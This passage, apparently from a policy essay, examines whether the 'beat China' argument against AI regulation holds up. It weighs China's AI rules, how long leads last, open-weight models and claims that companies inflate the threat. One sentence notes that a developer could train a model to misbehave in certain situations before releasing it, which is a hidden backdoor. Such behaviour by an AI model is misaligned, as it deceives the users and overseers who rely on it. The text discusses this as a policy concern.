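The illustration also holds only if China's speed doesn't depend on America's. If Chinese developers advance partly by copying American work, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the lead would shrink less than in the table. But the lead could shrink more if AI does a growing share of AI research, because progress would then compound and two months lost early could grow into a much longer delay.

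### China's rules and the reach of American ones

Chinese AI companies are regulated too. Abiri writes that since July 2023, China has required security assessments and content reviews before companies offer generative AI to the public. Baidu waited about six months for the assessment of its chatbot ERNIE, almost as long as the average American lead. The process then got faster. Eleven companies had approval by early September 2023, most of the leading models later cleared the process within weeks, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Abiri also reports that analysts inside China warned the rules might slow Chinese companies more than Western ones.

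China's AI rules are mainly about political control. One Chinese chief executive joked in 2023 that the country's models couldn't count to ten, because eight and nine together recall the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. A model could avoid every forbidden subject and still help someone design a pathogen. Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* points out that China already has an extensive framework for AI risks, but this doesn't settle whether Chinese models are safe.

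For the third premise, though, the purpose of a rule hardly matters, because a month's delay sets a laboratory back equally whether it is for censorship or safety testing. The timing of the rule matters more. The Chinese review comes before public release, so a laboratory can go on training while it waits, which makes the review a lighter burden than a rule that interrupts training.

An American state can impose some requirements on Chinese companies that sell chatbots there, although it may be difficult to collect a fine from a company with no American assets. If a Chinese model is downloadable, the state could regulate an American cloud company that hosts it, but the host didn't train the model and can't honestly report how the developer tested it. A rule requiring such a report would therefore burden OpenAI but not the Chinese developer.

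Here the third premise is true, but the advantage may be small. A developer that doesn't have to publish a safety protocol saves only the time and money needed to publish one. The advantage is large only if the American rule is a large burden, so the argument again depends on the second premise.

### What the extra speed is worth

Abiri calls the opposing view the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every month gained by moving faster is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. It relies on the assumptions that a lead won by deregulation would last (the "durable lead"), that rules slow companies noticeably (confusingly named "low drag"), and that reaching the frontier first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

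Abiri argues that AI capabilities spread too fast for a lead to last. The cost of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in two years. DeepSeek reportedly spent $6 million on training to match an OpenAI model that cost roughly $100 million, though DeepSeek's total development costs were probably much higher. Researchers publish their methods and change employers, and hackers steal secrets. Capabilities spread this way while the United States had about ten times China's AI computing power. Leads over other American companies don't last either. Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch's index for about a year after March 2023, and that no later model stayed there much longer than three months.

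Catching up is different from overtaking, though the same evidence can feed a fear of being overtaken. A follower can copy a method that already works for a fraction of what it cost to discover, but copying stops helping once the follower draws level. Epoch AI's index supports this distinction, since every model at its frontier since 2023 has been American and the gap has never fallen below four months. However, Stanford HAI reports that American and Chinese models have traded places at the top of performance rankings several times since early 2025, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 reached first place for coding agents in 2026. China can evidently pass the United States on particular measures, but it hasn't yet done so on Epoch AI's index, the broadest of these measures.

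Skipping a safety test may gain only a short lead, but any resulting harm can last much longer. Abiri accepts that skipping it could still be rational if a year of superiority brought a decisive advantage, such as a breakthrough in defense. The disagreement is therefore about what a country could do with a few months' lead. It could probably not do very much if AI improves gradually. It might be able to do a great deal if the first AGI can rapidly build better ones, but it would then be deploying its least tested system when a mistake would matter most.

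This is close to Abiri's objection to the third assumption. In the near term, Abiri expects racing without safeguards to make cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier. Later, it could put biological weapons within reach of small groups, and eventually it could leave people with AGI they can't control. Some of these dangers don't depend on which country built the model. For example, an American lead wouldn't protect anyone from an accident in an American laboratory.

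A lead in AI is useful if someone uses the time to strengthen defenses. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline experiment in which GLM 5.3, a downloadable Chinese model, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backward from published security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Software developers therefore have about four months to fix the flaws that the strongest closed models can exploit before anyone can download a model with similar abilities. A rule that gave developers early access to the strongest closed models would make the lead more useful, even if it delayed general release.

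### Whether rules on open models would help China

Some evidence supports the claim that developers will build on Chinese models if they can't get American ones. Jin and colleagues find that American researchers use Chinese open models about as much as Chinese researchers do. Software developers in both countries adopted them quickly, although growth leveled off sooner in the United States. American patents hardly mention Chinese models, but company scientists discuss them freely in their papers, so Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers prefer to leave them out of patents.

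Yet Chinese open models spread this far without any American law against releasing open models. Jin and colleagues connect their rise to a different American policy. Around major US policy events, mostly export controls, Chinese developers made many more copies of language-model projects to work on than before. Weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project, compared with 0.012 for American projects. The timing doesn't prove that the controls caused the increase, but it makes safety regulation an unlikely cause.

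American open models also help China directly. Jin and colleagues find that Chinese developers use them extensively, so releasing more of them would strengthen both American influence and Chinese engineering.

Keeping an AI model closed because it has a dangerous capability can delay defenders more than attackers, according to Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). A foreign intelligence agency can steal the model, imitate it or build another, while the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software mostly have to wait. With the paper's baseline numbers, a sophisticated attacker has an estimated 61 percent chance of finding a substitute within a year, compared with about 50 percent for a defender.

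That supports Zuckerberg's doubts about secrecy, but it doesn't show that a company should publish its weights. Secrecy delays China least, because China has its own laboratories and spies. Small-time criminals could never have built such a model and have few substitutes, so they gain almost the full capability when one becomes public, and nobody can recall it afterward. They may be the strongest reason to restrict an open model. However, Commey chose the numbers in the analysis rather than measuring them, and each of the four release policies it compares comes out best under some assumptions.

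## Do AI companies inflate the Chinese threat for their own benefit?

People who warn Washington about China say it works. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favor regulating AI switch to talking about beating the Chinese when he brings up China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer it was an open secret: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

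AI companies have a motive to exaggerate the Chinese threat, because it works so well as an argument against regulation. The missile gap showed that a motive to exaggerate doesn't prove exaggeration, so the charge has to rest on what particular people said and whether it was true.

### What the critics found

The AI Now Institute made its case in 2023 mostly by collecting examples. It found companies and lobbyists citing the race with China to oppose antitrust and privacy law and to seek more public money for AI. For example, in September 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce warned that a federal privacy bill could make American companies less competitive in that race. Such warnings assume that Chinese companies can do as they like with people's data. The institute responded that China has its own laws on this, while accepting that the Chinese state spies on its citizens and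 may not enforce those laws well. It showed that lobbyists were wrong about China's rules, but said much less about whether they also misjudged its abilities in AI.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, disputes the threat itself. His core argument, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), is that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and almost nobody outside the West describes AI as a US-China race for global dominance. He argues that the race to AGI that does exist is mostly between American companies, and that many of the people who promote the idea of a US-China race stand to gain from it through their investments, looser regulation or political influence.

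The legal scholars Arbel and Tokson added in Lawfare in May 2026 that a race implies a finish line and that competition in AI has none.

These are good objections to one version of the China argument's first premise, in which Beijing is racing to build superintelligence in order to dominate the world. They are much weaker against a plainer version, in which Chinese companies build better products and the Chinese army uses them, because a country can lose its lead to a rival that isn't racing. And some Chinese companies do want AGI. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive called it the company's primary objective. Ó hÉigeartaigh also grants that AI might at some point give whoever is ahead a lasting advantage.

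In May 2026, Transformer investigated the financial interests of those warning about China. Scale AI, which prepares data for AI models, and the software company Palantir pushed for more military spending on AI to counter China. Scale received a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read essay in 2024 warning that the free world's survival was at stake. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers and reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

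So raising alarm about China can be very profitable. But the profits don't show that the alarm was false, or even insincere, because someone who really believed that AI would decide the fate of the free world would probably invest in it too.

The investigation also found that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state program to build AGI would need to do. This is better evidence than the absence of AGI from most official plans, because a government can keep quiet about a goal more easily than it can hide an enormous collection of chips.

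These critics are less independent of each other than they look. Transformer's article draws on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), which the article's author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) rely on both that paper and *The Most Dangerous Fiction* to argue that some promoters of the race believe in it and others may be inflating the threat. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, has its own cause, since it supports work on catastrophic risks, but it also has ties to AI companies. It once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.

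*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examined six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped statements from the hearings into three themes. Two were that AI will bring enormous benefits and that nobody can stop it. The third was "AI nationalism," the belief that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's values and interests.

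Only a few of the passages Leach quotes are about China. In one, Senator Chris Coons worries that Chinese AI will reinforce the values of the Communist Party. In another, Rijul Gupta, the chief executive of the AI company DeepMedia, urges senators not to adopt the Chinese model, by which he means state-driven regulation. His complaint that China regulates too much fits poorly with the China argument, which assumes that Chinese companies operate freely.

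Leach presents representative passages rather than counts, so the study can't show how often witnesses brought up China or whether this changed any senator's mind. The number of participants is unclear, because Leach says in one place that ten of sixteen came from industry and in another that there were 21 witnesses.

### Checking particular claims

Kaufmann's four signs of threat inflation are implausible claims, a pattern of assuming the worst on unrelated questions, double standards for evidence, and circular reasoning. They are easier to apply to a single statement than to a whole industry.

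In the clearest case, Sam Altman claimed in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project." When intelligence officials asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things," according to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*. Kanchwala (2026) adds in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* that the intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a program. China published a national AI plan in July 2017, but that is very different from running a secret crash program.

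This fits Kaufmann's first sign about as well as anything an AI executive has said, but it is weaker evidence of lying than some retellings suggest. Futurism writes that an official concluded Altman had made it all up, but the official is quoted as saying only that the claim served as a sales pitch. Altman could have heard a rumor and repeated it because it was useful. All of these accounts come from a single report in the *New Yorker*. And Altman was asking for money rather than freedom from regulation.

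Seven years later, in 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the US government fund its own Manhattan Project-style program to reach AGI first, as Rendall and colleagues note.

OpenAI's description of DeepSeek is harder to judge. In its March 2025 proposals to the White House, OpenAI called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available." It warned that the Chinese Communist Party could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm, and that Chinese law required DeepSeek to hand over users' data on demand. OpenAI wanted the United States and its close allies to ban Chinese models.

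Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project replied that the Chinese state did not subsidize DeepSeek or control its use. He also accused OpenAI of conflating DeepSeek's open-weight model with the China-based platform for its app.

Mueller is right that the difference matters. If a company in Ohio runs the model on its own computers, its customers' data doesn't have to go to China. But the other half of OpenAI's warning still holds, because a developer could train a model to misbehave in certain situations before releasing it, and downloading it wouldn't fix that. Neither OpenAI's passage nor Mueller's denial gives any figures on subsidies.

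"State-controlled" could mean that Beijing can give DeepSeek orders or that Beijing runs it. The first is plausible for any large Chinese company. Chinese authorities have reportedly warned the country's AI leaders not to travel to the United States, and the government has announced a trillion-yuan investment in AI and robotics, according to Amadori and colleagues. Neither shows that the government manages DeepSeek day to day or has given it money. OpenAI had grounds for saying that the state could interfere with DeepSeek, but it wrote as if the state already ran the company.

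That is fairly mild inflation. The same document's assessment of the R1 model was hardly alarmist, and OpenAI was more careful in its claims about DeepSeek's capabilities than in its claims about who controlled the company.

Advertising is much less careful. The American Edge Project, which has received over $85 million from Meta, paid for advertisements that called AI regulation "pro-China legislation," according to Responsible Statecraft. Costigan's *Why Do We Need AGI?* describes another of the group's advertisements, in which the screen turns red and a voice announces that "China has a darker vision of AI" over the photograph of the man who faced down tanks in Beijing in 1989. China's government does use technology for repression, so the line has some basis, but it has no bearing on whether an American safety law would help China.

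In 2026 the group's chief executive, Doug Kelly, claimed that there was a coordinated Chinese propaganda push to stop Americans from building data centers, and that lawmakers who called for more regulation were "walking right into it." Capelouto (2026) described the idea that China was meaningfully driving the opposition as far-fetched in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*.

The American Edge Project claims that China benefits in disputes over antitrust law, state AI laws and local data centers, though these issues have little to do with one another. This is Kaufmann's second sign. The claim about data centers is also close to circular, because once opposition counts as evidence of Chinese influence, every new opponent seems to confirm the threat.

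Some arguments against regulation cite accurate facts about China but draw conclusions that don't follow from them. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said it showed that President Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, which Sacks said had "hamstrung" American companies. R1 did show that the competition was close, but it wasn't evidence that the order had held American companies back. By OpenAI's own assessment, they had built models at least as good as R1 while the order was in force.

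### One threat and several wish lists

Abiri points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all framed their 2025 submissions on the AI Action Plan around international competition. Their policy recommendations differed more than one might expect if the companies were simply following the evidence about China.

| Company | Its business | What it has asked for, citing China or foreign rivals |
|---|---|---|
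| OpenAI | Selling access to closed models | Freedom to train on copyrighted text; relief from state AI laws |
| Meta | Advertising, alongside open-weight models | Freedom to release open models |
| Nvidia | Selling chips | Looser limits on chip exports |
| Anthropic | Selling access to closed models | Tighter limits on China's access to chips, together with some regulation at home |
| Scale AI and Palantir | Data and software, including for the military | More military spending on AI |

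Nvidia and Anthropic contradict each other on chip exports to China. Nvidia argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Sacks has similarly argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. But Anthropic has described a scenario for 2028 in which policymakers leave loopholes in the chip controls and Chinese companies use American computing power to catch up with or even overtake American ones. At least one of the two companies is wrong about chips, and each recommends the policy that would help its own business. Looser controls would bring Nvidia more customers, while tighter ones would leave Anthropic's Chinese competitors short of hardware.

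The policies these companies favor depend on more than the Chinese threat. Commercial interest predicts them fairly well, since someone who knew only what the companies sell could guess most of the table's last column.

The executives may still be sincere. A person who thinks chips will decide everything may be more likely to join Anthropic, and one who thinks American influence depends on open models may be more likely to build them. In that case the belief led to the business. The executives may also have talked themselves into a belief that suits their business. From outside, both cases look the same as lying.

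Changes over time in what executives say are slightly more revealing. Mark Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square in 2016 while he was courting the Chinese government, according to Transformer, and in 2018 he warned the Senate about Chinese competitors. By August 2026 he was writing in favor of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals," according to Rendall and colleagues. His message could have changed because his company had given up on the Chinese market or because he had changed his mind about China.

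The table also shows the remedies these companies ask for, not the size of the threat. They could all be right that China is dangerous and still ask for policies that suit them.

### Why some of the concern is reasonable

Chinese AI companies are close behind American ones, probably by several months on difficult work, and executives don't always exaggerate how close they are. In 2026 Altman told CNBC that Chinese technology companies were near the frontier in some areas and behind in others, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China's AI Rise 'Remarkable'*. The independent measurements show about the same. In the same article, Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, says only that American companies should "worry a little bit" about the subsidies their Chinese competitors receive.

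Government officials have worried about China too, often with no financial stake in the companies. Senior Biden officials told Axios that they had calculated every move on AI to keep China from winning. Their chip controls hurt Nvidia, so they weren't just doing what the industry wanted.

The officials who agree with AI companies about China haven't been entirely independent of the industry. Transformer reports that Eric Schmidt and other technology leaders, investors and foundations appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. The ties were closer under Trump. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had been a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, another of Trump's senior technology appointees, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Agreement from such officials is weaker evidence for the companies' claims about China than agreement from people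 without ties to the industry.

Chinese leaders' own view is probably better evidence. They believe that falling behind in AI would make it easier for the United States to cut short China's rise, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Fear Drives the AI 'Cold War' Between America and China*. A government that believes this will compete hard whether or not it cares about AGI.

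American talk may be adding to that fear. At a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the new US AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules (Transformer reported this, citing Samm Sacks, who was there). Rendall and colleagues worry that China may feel compelled to race if the American story becomes widely accepted. The exaggerated claims would then come true, and the people who made them would seem to have been right all along.

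### The same charge against companies that want to slow down

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and also warned that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger." He asked for continued chip controls and an effort to bring China under similar limits on the pace of development.

David Sacks called the proposal regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the government to write rules that protect it from competitors. Six days after the essay appeared, Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) made the same charge in more detail. Amodei had published the essay the day after news broke that Anthropic planned to raise $100 billion by selling shares to the public. Anthropic had also signed up for vast amounts of computing power and had not slowed its own work at the time. One Chinese researcher told the newspaper that established companies could absorb the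 cost of safety tests and outside audits, while smaller ones would struggle.

The point about costs is fair, and it applies to plenty of regulation outside AI. But Global Times belongs to the Chinese state, and the analysts it interviewed all work in China. Its article also praises Chinese open-weight models, whose developers would benefit if Washington did not restrict them. China's Foreign Ministry, asked about Amodei's warning, also condemned "fear-mongering." A government accused of being a threat has an obvious reason to call the threat inflated, just as Khrushchev had a reason to boast about his missiles. Sacks has interests as well. Transformer lists him as an investor in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI.

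If self-interest explains both why a company opposes regulation and why it supports regulation, it would have explained whatever the company did. The charge is worth little without a prediction that could fail. For example, a company that raises the Chinese threat only for profit should stop when doing so becomes expensive. If a company kept warning about China while accepting a rule that cost it more than it cost its rivals, that would be fairly good evidence against the charge.
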